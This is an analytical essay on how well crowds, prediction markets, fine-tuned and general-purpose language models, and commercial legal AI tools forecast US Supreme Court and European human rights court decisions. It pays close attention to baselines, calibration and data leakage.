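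Blackman opened a seventeenth season in October 2025 with The Volokh Conspiracy's *Oyez! Oyez! Oyez!* (2025), but he appears not to have published the crowd's accuracy for that term. The following spring, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito*, he wrote that interest in the league had faded. He thinks that AI agents now predict cases far better than his old algorithm did and that the court has become more predictable. The second explanation is a little hard to reconcile with his own remark that 2024 was less predictable than some recent terms. SCOTUSblog's *Statpack OT24 Final June 27* (2025) also shows the share of unanimous decisions falling from 50 percent in the 2022 term to 42 percent in 2024, though a divided court can be predictable.

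The 2024 winner, Kirill Muzyka, was a political science student from St. Petersburg with no American legal training. He scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, or about 11 misses in 495 votes at ten points a vote. He got about 98 percent of that term's votes right, compared with about 68 percent for the older statistical models.

The winner of a large contest is usually both skilled and lucky. The points may not reliably count votes, since the 2021 announcement gives a perfect score of 5,900 for 59 cases, while ten points for each of nine justices would total only 5,310. But timing probably explains a good deal of Muzyka's success. He relies mainly on oral argument and listens for friendly questions, because justices may press both sides but rarely help the side they will vote against. He finds Samuel Alito, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson easy to read, and John Roberts, Clarence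 Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett harder. This limits what oral argument can reveal, since Roberts and Barrett often cast the deciding votes in divided cases.

A player who waits until June can also guess who will write the remaining opinions, which is a clue to who won. The justices divide the majority opinions from each month's arguments fairly evenly, so once most of a month's rulings are out, those who have yet to write one are likely to write the rest. A model that forecasts on the day of argument has none of this information, so it's unfair to judge it against the crowd's final score.

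### Which players to listen to

FantasySCOTUS predictions count equally, whatever each player's record, unless someone weights or selects the players. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, tested how much choosing among the players improves the forecasts. Their data covered six terms starting in 2011, with 7,284 players, 425 cases and 636,859 predicted votes. The average player took part in 1.09 terms, and only six people played in all six terms.

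The researchers kept each player's last prediction for each justice in each case, which left 545,845 predictions. They then built crowds by combining simple rules. Some rules required a minimum number of past cases, a minimum past accuracy or a statistically significant record. Others kept only the top-ranked players or gave higher-ranked players more weight. This gave them 277,201 crowds to test, from every combination of 99 crowd sizes, 100 experience settings and 28 ways of filtering and weighting, plus the plain majority of all players.

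| Crowd | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict reversal) | 64.6% | 61.5% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Most accurate player so far | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Most accurate player with at least five past cases | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best of the 277,201 crowds | 80.8% | 77.1% |

Following the whole crowd was barely more accurate than always predicting reversal. Following the person with the best record so far was no better, presumably because someone who has predicted only one case and got it right has a perfect record. Requiring at least five past predictions excludes many people who were lucky early on, and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

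The best crowd used the 22 most accurate players with at least five past cases. It weighted each of them in proportion to

exp(−0.1 × *rank*),

so the top player had about 11 percent of the total weight and the 22nd about 1 percent.

Katz and colleagues tested their choice of players on later cases by ranking players for each forecast using only cases the court had already decided. This is decent evidence that skill at predicting the court persists. They did not test their choice of crowd in the same way. The number 22 and the weight of 0.1 come from the crowd that was most accurate over the whole six years, and nobody could have known in 2011 to use them. A cleaner test would have chosen the crowd on the first three terms and scored it on the last three.

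A fairer estimate is the average of all 277,201 crowds, which beat "always reverse" by 9.5 percentage points on cases, getting about 74 percent right. With 425 cases, the standard error is about two points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also note that a sensible guess at a good crowd, such as ten players with at least ten past cases each, would have been among the better ones. All but eight of the crowds beat the baseline on cases, but these results are not independent. The crowds all drew on the same players and the same rulings, so if those six terms happened to suit the best players, nearly every crowd would have benefited.

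The paper's accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the plain majority predicted reversal in only about 44 percent of cases, while the court reversed in 65 percent. Its predictions of reversal were right about 85 percent of the time, but its predictions of affirmance were right only about half the time. The 2002 experts also predicted too few reversals. The scores for individual votes imply a much smaller shortfall in predicted votes to reverse, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers turned predicted votes into predicted outcomes. Still, the best crowd predicted reversal about as often as the court reversed, which suggests that good players differ from the rest partly in knowing the base rate.

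The cutoff for predictions could have inflated all of these figures. Players' predictions counted if they were entered "before midnight on the date of decision", and the court releases its opinions at about 10 in the morning. If the researchers meant the midnight after the ruling, some players could have entered the result once it was public, unless the site had already closed the case.

### Ten million dollars on the tariffs

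In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40 percent. Uninformed people have a reason to stay out because traders lose money when they are wrong, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong has a reason to trade.

As of March 2026, the largest betting market on a legal question concerned *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The issue was whether a 1977 emergency powers law allowed the president to impose tariffs. On September 2, 2025, the two biggest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, each opened a contract on whether the Supreme Court would rule in favor of the tariffs. Traders wagered more than $10 million.

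Through September and October, prices on Polymarket implied that the government had roughly a 40 to 50 percent chance of winning, and Kalshi's sometimes fell into the 30s. Neither market moved much on the days the two sides filed their briefs. On the morning of the argument, November 5, the government's chances stood at about 40 percent. They began to fall when Solicitor General John Sauer started speaking for the government, and reached 18 percent before the challengers' lawyer spoke. After the argument they settled at about 25 percent, then rose to the mid-30s early in 2026 before falling back. In February the court ruled six to three against the tariffs (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in review*).

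The market favored the correct outcome before the argument and favored it more strongly afterward. Its Brier score on the case improved from 0.16, using that morning's price, to 0.0625 (0.25²), using the price after the argument. But reporters for the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* heard the same argument, and both papers reported skepticism among the justices. The price quantified that impression, but we can't tell from it whether Sauer argued badly or the justices merely revealed what they already thought.

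One ruling can't show whether the price was well calibrated, because the government could only win or lose. A forecaster who gave the government a 25 percent chance thought defeat was 75 percent likely, and one who stayed at 40 percent thought it was 60 percent likely. The defeat therefore favors the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. It favors someone who gave the government a 1 percent chance even more, though that person may simply have been overconfident. The months of price changes don't solve this problem, because every price was a forecast of the same ruling.

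A study would need about 75 independent contracts priced near 25 percent to distinguish a true frequency of 25 percent from one of 35 percent by two standard errors. The court heard only 59 cases in its 2025 term, by Bomboy's count, and only some of them could have had a price near 25 percent.

Nobody appears to have published a study that pools court markets over many years. The nearest is *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which uses Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on many subjects. It finds that prices on political questions are often too close to 50 percent, so events with low prices happen even less often than those prices imply. If court contracts have the same bias, the government's real chances after the argument were below 25 percent. But the bias varies with the subject and the time left on a contract, so a correction based on elections might well be wrong for courts. The bias was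 also stronger in large political trades on Kalshi, a pattern that was weaker and less reliable on Polymarket.

Even a pooled study would mostly cover famous cases, because those attract traders. Muzyka finds high-profile constitutional cases easier to predict than technical disputes about statutes, which he thinks the justices often come to without firm views. If he is right, good calibration on cases like the tariff case would be weak evidence of how well markets predict the rest of the court's rulings.

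### Turning a ruling into yes or no

A betting contract has to pay out on one side or the other, but court rulings often don't clearly favor either side. The justices may agree on a result without a majority agreeing on the reason, send a case back on procedural grounds, or dismiss it without deciding anything. Whoever writes the contract has to decide in advance how each of these outcomes will count. Interest-rate futures avoid this problem because they settle based on a published number.

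Good Judgment Open asked forecasters whether the Supreme Court would explicitly overrule the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The doctrine told courts to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and two fishing cases gave the justices a chance to abandon it. The answer would be "No" if the justices merely clarified the doctrine, decided the case without reaching the issue, or failed to decide it that term. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, so the answer was "Yes". A forecaster who put 30 percent on "No" would have received the same score whether they thought the justices might uphold the doctrine or might not rule in time.

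Even a carefully worded contract can leave it unclear whether an event meets its terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post about prediction markets, gives the example of a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. The contract covered his being prevented from carrying out his duties, which in theory might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the terms, so the price of a contract on an ambiguous ruling partly reflects how traders expect that person to interpret it.

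FantasySCOTUS simply drops cases that the justices dismiss. Katz and colleagues likewise removed cases that never reached a decision, including two that had attracted thousands of predictions before the parties settled or the court dismissed them. The published accuracy figures therefore apply only to cases that end in a ruling, and a lawyer with a pending case doesn't yet know whether it will.

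## Language models tested on Supreme Court terms they had not seen

Stiglitz reran the older models to compare them with his own, which he calls the Experience Model after Holmes's remark that the life of the law has been experience, not logic. The older models used a table of coded facts about each case, whereas his uses a language model to make a forecast from the documents the justices read and the questions they ask.

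### From briefs to a probability

For each argued case from the 2010 to 2024 terms, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and outside groups, and the transcript of the oral argument. This gave him about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes. He left out news coverage and commentary, partly to find out what a machine could learn from the case itself and partly because some cases attract little comment.

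Most of a brief has nothing to do with how the justices will vote, and a model with only a thousand cases to learn from can easily mistake an irrelevant detail for a pattern. He therefore prompted leading language models to reduce the documents to a set of features. Some describe the legal stakes, such as how the choice of rule would affect courts and agencies. Others record how often each justice questioned each side at argument, whether the questions were friendly or hostile, and who interrupted whom. He added basic facts, such as the lower court and the subject, and put everything into one structured file per case.

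He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, on the terms from 2010 to 2023. Given a case file and one justice's name, the model had to predict "reverse" or "affirm". He used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Training took three or four hours on a single chip. The quality of the files mattered more than the training settings. In one early run, some of the files were malformed, and fixing them raised accuracy by two to four percentage points.

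To make a forecast, he runs each pairing of a justice and a case through the model several times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and averages the results to estimate the probability that the justice will vote to reverse. He then combines the nine probabilities into one for the case using the simulation described earlier, which runs 10,000 imaginary votes per case with some correlation between justices.

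The model forecasts each justice separately, but every file includes questions from all the justices, so it can pick up patterns that link one justice's behavior to another's vote. For instance, Clarence Thomas says little at argument but tends to vote to reverse when Sonia Sotomayor is critical of the party defending the lower court's ruling.

### Five more cases than "always reverse"

On the held-out 2024 term, the model predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases correctly. The best older model correctly predicted 68 percent of votes and 75 percent of cases.

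| Forecaster, October 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% (41 of 56) |
| Experience Model | 74% | 82% (46 of 56) |
| Experience Model without oral argument | 70% | 71% (40 of 56) |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% (42 of 55) |

Stiglitz notes that his model, unlike most others, predicts case outcomes more accurately than individual votes. The naive baseline does too, because the share of cases that ended in reversal was higher than the share of votes for reversal. The model beats the baseline by about nine points on both measures.

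For case outcomes, the model's nine-point lead over "always reverse" amounts to five decisions. His precision and recall figures show that the model predicted "affirm" nine times and was right seven times. "Always reverse" would have been right in only the other two cases. Nine tosses of a fair coin split seven to two or more unevenly, in either direction, about 18 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model is more accurate than "always reverse".

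The evidence that the model can recognize an affirmance is much stronger. It predicted nine affirmances and was right about seven. The court affirmed in only 15 of the 56 cases, so nine cases picked at random would include two or three affirmances, and the chance of seven or more is below one in a thousand. Still, the model missed eight of the 15. Stiglitz suggests that when the signals in a case are faint, the model defaults to predicting reversal because the court usually reverses.

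The score itself may also be too high. He lists five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong, but his breakdown of results by vote margin implies only three errors in unanimous cases. If the list and the rest of the breakdown are accurate, the model got at most 44 cases right, or 79 percent, and its lead shrinks to three cases.

The result on votes is more reliable. The model predicted over 40 more votes correctly than the baseline did, a lead of nearly nine points. With the same allowance for correlated votes as before, the standard error is about three and a half points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck.

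Human players remained well ahead on votes, at 81 percent, though they had the advantage of forecasting later. The model did slightly better on case outcomes. Among the 54 cases that Stiglitz sorts by margin, it got 44 right and the crowd got 42. They scored the same on unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 decisions, and the model got one more right than the crowd among the 7–2 decisions and one more among the 8–1 decisions. Stiglitz summarizes the result as "Outperforms humans", but a two-case difference is weak support for that claim.

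### How good the probabilities are

The model's Brier score for votes is 0.17, half the 0.35 that Stiglitz uses as his benchmark. Against the tougher benchmark of always giving the base rate, the skill score is

1 − 0.17 / 0.226 ≈ 0.25,

so the model removes about a quarter of the error that the base rate leaves. For cases, its Brier score is 0.16 and the base rate would have scored 0.196, which gives a skill score of about 18 percent. He also describes the model's Brier score as close to that of human superforecasters, but such comparisons mean little unless both sides answered the same questions. A forecaster with no skill at all can earn a very low Brier score on questions with lopsided base rates.

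The calibration error is 0.058 for votes, meaning that the model's probabilities were off by about six points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some gap between forecast and frequency, because each of the ten bins contains a limited number of votes. With 500 independent votes, luck alone would produce an average gap of about four points, and the gap would probably be larger here because votes in the same case aren't independent. For cases, the error is 0.09, or nine points, and luck would account for six or seven of them. The model may be very well calibrated, but one term is too short to show it.

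The model was right in every case where it was at least 75 percent confident. This is useful to a litigant, but it is also a sign of underconfidence, since some forecasts made with 80 percent confidence should turn out wrong. Stiglitz doesn't say how many cases this covers. The spread of the forecasts suggests about fourteen, and a well-calibrated model would get all fourteen right about one time in ten.

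He also uses the probabilities to test a theory about lawsuits. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties settle when one side is bound to lose, so the disputes that reach a judge should be close to even. The model's forecasts seem to fit the theory, since they cluster somewhat above 50 percent, average 65 percent, and include very few near-certain losers. But a model also gives middling probabilities when it has little information about a case. A well-calibrated forecaster who knew only the reversal rate would make every case look fairly close. The justices decided 23 of the 54 tabulated cases unanimously, so many of the cases presumably weren't close for them.

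### Could the rulings have leaked in?

Llama 3.1 can't have trained on the results, because Meta released it before the term began. But Stiglitz doesn't name the models that extracted the features or give their training cutoffs. He began posting forecasts in September 2025, when every ruling from the 2024 term was already public, so a leading model of that period may well have trained on news about some of them.

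The experiment on oral argument provides an indirect check on whether the features from the briefs and lower-court decisions carried traces of the rulings. A second version of the model used the same features but nothing from the argument. It should have scored well if those traces were present, but it got one fewer case right than "always reverse" and correctly predicted only three of the 15 affirmances. Any leak through the briefs was therefore probably slight.

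The remaining features come from the argument. A language model judged whether each justice's questions were friendly or hostile to each side, and if its training data included reports of the vote, they might have influenced those judgments. This matters because the argument features account for the entire lead over the baseline on cases. There's no particular sign that this happened, but the design doesn't rule it out.

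Leakage could also have lowered the score. The extracting models had very likely seen text about the rulings of the 2010s, which were in the prediction model's training set. If hindsight influenced the features for those cases but not for the 2024 cases, the prediction model would have learned to give the features too much weight and would have done worse on the test term.

Stiglitz's live forecasts for the 2025 term don't have this problem, but his paper dates from April 2026, before that term ended, so it has no score for them.

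### Which justices the model could predict

The model correctly predicted 86 percent of the votes of Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson but only 67 percent of Samuel Alito's. Stiglitz takes this as partial evidence against the theory that justices vote only on ideology. If they did, the justices at both ends of the court should be the easiest to predict. But Alito and Thomas were among the hardest, and John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, who are nearer the center, were fairly easy.

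But the justices don't all vote to reverse equally often. The precision and recall figures he gives for each of them imply what "always reverse" would have scored, to within a point or two:

| Justice | Model, votes right | "Always reverse" | Gain in points | Gain from adding oral argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 68% | 18 | ten points or more |
| Jackson | 86% | 71% | 15 | ten points or more |
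| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 15 | ten points or more |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 11 | little or none |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 11 | little or none |
| Kagan | 71% | 64% | 7 | modest |
| Roberts | 77% | 73% | 4 | modest |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 4 | little or none |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 | little or none |

Roberts and Kavanaugh look predictable because they usually voted to reverse. For them, the model did almost no better than guessing "reverse" every time. It improved on that guess by a good deal for Alito and Thomas, who voted to reverse less often. The gains are smallest for the conservatives nearest the center and largest for justices further out, roughly as the ideological theory predicts. Each row is based on only 53 to 57 votes, so differences of a few points between justices mean little.

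Some of the errors seem to come from relying too much on ideology. In *Thompson v. United States*, the model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold a man's conviction for making false statements, presumably because they rarely side with criminal defendants. They voted to reverse it because the statute covers false statements but not ones that are merely misleading. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the model predicted that the same two justices would vote against a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. Conservative justices have often used the First Amendment against regulation in recent years, but this time they voted to uphold the law.

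Oral argument helped most with Sotomayor, Jackson and Neil Gorsuch. Without it, the model correctly predicted about 55 percent of Gorsuch's votes, no better than always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz thinks that Sotomayor and Jackson reveal their leanings when they ask questions, while Gorsuch's approach to the law is too intricate to predict from the facts of a case alone. Kirill Muzyka, the FantasySCOTUS winner, agrees about Sotomayor and Jackson. He also finds Alito easy to read, but oral argument did little or nothing to improve the model's predictions of Alito's votes.

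Roberts once studied a sample of 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86 percent of the time. Stiglitz objects that such studies have no baseline, so oral argument will always look informative if the forecaster knows nothing else. His own experiment only partly meets this objection. Without oral argument, his model predicts case outcomes slightly less accurately than always guessing "reverse", so the eleven points that argument adds improve on a weak forecast. A model that read the briefs better might gain less from argument.

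### Why the June cases were easiest

Stiglitz found that the accuracy of the model's vote forecasts declined from December to May and then jumped in June. The model got about two-thirds of cases right in March, April and May, and 90 percent in June. One might expect the opposite, because the court tends to release its most contentious decisions in June, at the end of the term.

He explains that controversial cases are not necessarily hard to predict. Many of the big end-of-term disputes divide the justices along familiar lines, which the model learns best. The results by vote margin support this: the model correctly predicted 86 percent of votes in 6–3 decisions, 75 percent in unanimous ones and 66 percent in 7–2 decisions. A 9–0 ruling often settles a technical question on which the justices had no fixed views, or disposes of the case on a procedural point that hardly came up in the lower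 court. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, a dispute with some political potential ended in a unanimous ruling about jurisdiction, which the model failed to predict.

Stiglitz doesn't report how often the June cases ended in reversal. If nearly all of them did, always predicting reversal would also have worked well for those cases. The finding also has limited use on the day of argument, when nobody knows which decisions will take until June.

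Differences between subject areas also call for caution. The model got six of ten criminal procedure cases right, and 40 of the other 46. He suggests that the law in this area may leave judges more discretion, or that defendants facing prison pursue claims that a business would drop. Either could be true, but the low score may also be due to chance. If the model's ten errors had fallen at random, a given group of ten cases would have contained four or more of them about 7 percent of the time. That chance is higher for the worst of several areas, and criminal procedure was the worst of the six he compared at case level.

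### Asking a general-purpose model

Giving an ordinary chatbot the case documents and asking it how the justices will vote is much easier than fine-tuning a model, which takes data and some expertise. Stiglitz reports that Amit Haim and colleagues tried this on the 2023 term in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), and that their models got between 76 and 82 percent of cases right. The FantasySCOTUS crowd got 83 percent that term. At the court's usual reversal rate of about 71 percent, always predicting a reversal would have gotten about three to six fewer cases right than the language models in a term of 59.

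The 2023 term is a risky choice for such a test because its rulings were public by the summer of 2024. A model trained on later text may have had those rulings in its training data, so a score of 82 percent is little evidence that it can predict votes.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term opened, so none could have learned the rulings in training. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the researchers conclude that the usual accuracy figures overstated their ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's usual ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case.

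Suppose a forecaster always predicts that the six conservatives will vote one way and the three liberals the other, and can usually tell which side the conservatives will take. When the forecaster gets that side right, all nine predicted votes are correct if the court divides on those lines, and six are correct if it is unanimous. A forecaster who got that side right throughout a term made up half of unanimous decisions and half of ideological 6–3 splits would get 83 percent of votes right, slightly more than the human crowd got in 2024, while getting the split wrong in half the cases.

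A forecaster can predict votes fairly well and still get the big cases wrong. In the tariff case, a forecaster who expected all six conservatives to back the president would have predicted six of the nine votes correctly but picked the wrong winner. The birthright citizenship case, *Trump v. Barbara*, came out the same way. A better baseline for language models' vote predictions would be each justice's usual bloc, because "always reverse" is not demanding enough. Models would then get credit only for improving on the bloc-based predictions.

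Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the justices decided on narrow, often technical grounds. A likely reason is that the models respond to the topic. Commentary on the court focuses on its most bitter divisions, so a dispute about immigration or presidential power resembles many past disputes that ended 6–3. But the justices can often avoid the political question by ruling on jurisdiction or the wording of a statute, and they have some incentive to do so when they disagree about everything else.

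This seems to conflict with the finding that June's controversial cases were the easiest to predict. The results may differ because they come from different terms and different models. They are compatible, however, if accuracy depends on whether the justices actually decide the political question. The blocs are a good guide when the justices decide it, as in the Voting Rights Act case *Louisiana v. Callais*, but forecasts based on the blocs go wrong when the justices avoid it. It's hard to tell in advance which they will do.

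### SCOTUSbot and the birthright case

The best-known public forecaster of this kind is The Economist's SCOTUSbot. *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) describes it as a set of digital twins, one for each justice, based on their votes, speeches and writings. The magazine calls the bot's two earlier versions "reasonably accurate" on important rulings. A researcher had already tried simulating the nine justices in 2023, using a separate language model for each.

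In May 2026, the bot predicted that President Trump would lose the birthright citizenship case 8–1. He lost it 6–3 on June 30, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, rejecting Trump's proposed limits* (2026). Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented. WDBO reported that the court divided 5–4 on the constitutional question, because Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful but not that the Constitution forbade it.

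The bot correctly predicted that the president would lose, but it expected an 8–1 vote and the actual vote was 6–3. If the dissenter it expected was one of the three who dissented, it predicted seven of the nine votes correctly; otherwise, it predicted five. Predicting a unanimous defeat for the president would have got six right.

The bot deserves some credit for predicting the outcome, because Trump had brought the appeal and a rule of always siding with the petitioner would have failed. But the justices had sounded skeptical at argument, and most people who followed the case could have predicted that he would probably lose. The 8–1 forecast also came without a probability. The bot might have rated 8–1 as nearly certain or only slightly more likely than 7–2, and those two forecasts deserve very different scores. In another case, on whether Trump could fire Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve,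 the magazine reported a prediction of "a 7-2 or 6-3 defeat", with no probability for either split.

The magazine invited the public to compete with the bot on several cases from the 2025 term in Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which ran until July 1, 2026. The design is sensible because people and the bot answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, though it covers only headline cases. Neither organization appears to have published a comparison of the scores.

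### Three legal products and one geofence warrant

Lawyers are more likely to use a commercial legal product than a research model. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a small test of three such products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records, the testers gave each product the same briefs, record and transcript. In one long prompt, they told it to act as the court, predict every justice's vote with reasons, and draft the opinions. They published the answers on June 17, 2026, twelve days before the ruling, to show that the products had no access to the result.

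All three predicted that the justices would reverse the appeals court, where 14 of 15 judges had voted to affirm. Two predicted a 5–4 vote, with Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett among the dissenters. The third predicted 7–2, with those two in the majority. The testers did not reveal which product gave which answer.

The court reversed 6–3 in an opinion by Elena Kagan, with Alito among the dissenters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). All three products predicted the right outcome but were one vote off in the size of the majority, so none can have got more than eight of the nine votes right. Always predicting a reversal would also have got the outcome right, but the products did better than reporters at the argument, who had thought the court was leaning toward allowing these warrants.

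They were less successful at predicting the reasoning. In the simulations, most of the justices who voted to reverse objected to the warrant itself, which let police obtain more data in later stages without going back to a judge. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the actual court held only that obtaining the records was a search, and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. Chatrie could therefore still lose. A forecast of "reverse" gets the same score whether the defendant goes free or his case returns to a lower court.

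The testers ran the prompt only once on each product, and they stress that one case can't establish reliability. Repeating the run would at least have shown whether a product that forecast a 5–4 vote would do so consistently.

All these tests used older models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that by November 2026, specialized AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and general-purpose models were about six months behind. Nobody appears to have tested systems of that generation on a full Supreme Court term. Finished terms make poor tests for them because a model released in late 2026 may have trained on rulings from as recently as June. The first term that can cleanly test them began in October 2026, and most of its decisions won't arrive until 2027.

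### How courts could become harder to predict

Justice Sotomayor told an audience in Alabama in April 2026 that the success of AI predictions "shows we're way too predictable" and that the justices may not be opening their minds enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. She and Jackson are the two most predictable justices in Stiglitz's results.

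Stiglitz thinks predictability is good up to a point. People can obey the law more easily when they know what courts will do, and parties who agree about their chances tend to settle. But courts revise old doctrines only when someone brings a case that looks likely to lose. Thurgood Marshall doubted that the justices were ready to end school segregation before *Brown v. Board of Education*, and a model trained on the court's record would probably have predicted defeat. If litigants come to rely on forecasts, they will file fewer such cases, and each settlement leaves one fewer published opinion to guide others. Roberts worries that a judge might need "a great deal of courage" to rule against an algorithm's confident prediction.

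Appeals courts, where panels of judges hear each case, can make votes harder to predict by waiting to reveal who is on the panel. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., announces its panels about two months before argument, a practice it adopted partly in the hope that some parties would settle. Three other federal appeals courts wait until the morning of the argument. The Supreme Court can't use this method because all nine justices sit on nearly every case.

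The Court could issue more unsigned opinions, which would hide how each justice reasons. More drastically, it could stop publishing dissents, which would remove the individual votes that models like the Experience Model train on. France's highest administrative court allows no dissents, and Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Stiglitz acknowledges that ending published dissents would be a dramatic step for an American court and that hiding authorship might also change the decisions.

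Even then, the court would have to announce who won. Forecasters could still always predict reversal and be right about seven times in ten. They would also have the transcripts of oral argument, which accounted for all of the Experience Model's advantage over that rule in predicting case outcomes. He does not propose withholding the transcripts.

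## Studies that classify cases from the text of the judgment

Stiglitz's model uses briefs and transcripts that exist before the justices rule. Few other courts publish such documents, but many publish their judgments, so researchers who study courts outside the United States have mostly trained their models on those. Their papers often claim to predict judicial decisions and report accuracy of about 80 percent. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues argue in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that these results overstate how well the models predict, because the judges already knew the outcome when they wrote the text. They could leave out facts that turned out not to matter and emphasize the ones that did. A model can learn to recognize those choices, but it can't use them to predict a pending case, because nobody has written the judgment yet.

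### Finding, classifying and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) separates three tasks that often go by the name of prediction.

The simplest of these studies extract an outcome that the text already states. *Judgment outcome extraction for Swiss court rulings* does this with a set of matching rules, because most Swiss courts publish no list of outcomes and each words its rulings a little differently. This work involves no forecasting, but forecasters need counts of past outcomes to calculate base rates.

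Classification means hiding the outcome and inferring it from the rest of the judgment. The *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) includes such a task, in which a language model reads the "Court Findings" section of a judgment from Jiangsu Province and lists the types of compensation involved. The paper calls this prediction, although the findings are part of the judgment.

Forecasting requires documents that existed before the ruling. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and it is one of the few courts outside the United States that publish such documents. For roughly 15 to 20 percent of applications, it sends the accused government a summary of the facts and a list of questions, often years before it decides the case. These documents are known as communicated cases.

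In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting court judgments and found that only about 7 percent, or around ten papers, actually predicted them.

### Word counts from Strasbourg

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, classified 584 cases under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life) of the Convention. They chose the cases so that the court had found a violation in exactly half.

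The researchers cut out the section that announces the result. They counted how often the 2,000 most common words and short phrases appeared in each remaining section, and grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 topics. They then used a support vector machine to label each case "violation" or "no violation". This algorithm gives each word or topic a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the cases and tested it on the other tenth, repeating this until they had tested every case.

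| Text used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50% |
| "Law" section (legal arguments and the court's reasoning) | 62% |
| "Circumstances" section (what happened to the applicant) | 76% |
| Topics | 78% |
| Circumstances and topics together | 79% |

Some of the patterns make legal sense. For instance, a topic about long prison sentences was associated with findings of no violation of Article 3, which matches the court's case law.

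The section on the circumstances of the case predicted the outcome better than any other section. Aletras and colleagues take this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no "Law" section, which would lower that section's score whatever judges respond to. Aletras and colleagues attribute the missing sections to complaints that the court found inadmissible, which count as non-violations. That can't explain all 360, because the sample contains only 292 non-violations.

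The court also writes the circumstances section itself. The researchers acknowledge that judges might describe the facts in a way that suits the result, but suggest the problem is limited because the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its account. These are good reasons to doubt that the court distorts the facts badly, but weaker reasons to rule out small choices of emphasis, which a word-counting model could still pick up.

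Aletras and colleagues used judgments because they couldn't get the applications and briefs. They say their method would work for forecasting only if judgments are similar enough to those documents, and that this needs more evidence.

### What a balanced sample hides

Using equal numbers of violations and non-violations is a sensible way to test whether the words carry any information, since a model that has learned nothing will score 50 percent. But an equal split removes the base rate, which a forecaster needs, and makes the naive baseline look much weaker than it is.

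Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, shows how much balancing the sample can matter. A collection of the court's English-language cases from 2017 contained 1,230 violations of this article and 170 non-violations, so always predicting "violation" would have been right 88 percent of the time. On a balanced sample, that baseline would be right 50 percent of the time. A model that correctly labels 75 percent of the violations and 75 percent of the non-violations would therefore be 25 points more accurate than the baseline on a balanced sample, but 13 points less accurate on the full collection. In the full collection, it would correctly label about 128 of the 170 non-violations but also label about 308 violations as non-violations, so only 29 percent of its "no violation" predictions would be right.

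As with the 2002 Supreme Court trees, the model's labels could still improve a probability forecast. A "no violation" label raises the probability of no violation from 12 percent to 29 percent, and a "violation" label lowers it to about 4 percent. Forecasting with these probabilities gives a skill score of about 12 percent, a small improvement and probably much less than a reader who saw only "75 percent against 50" would expect.

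A model can also have a good overall score but predict one type of outcome poorly. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) tested a leading model separately on positive outcomes, where a ruling expands the scope of the law, and negative outcomes, where a ruling narrows it. The model's F1 score was 75 out of 100 for positive outcomes but 10 for negative ones, worse than random guessing.

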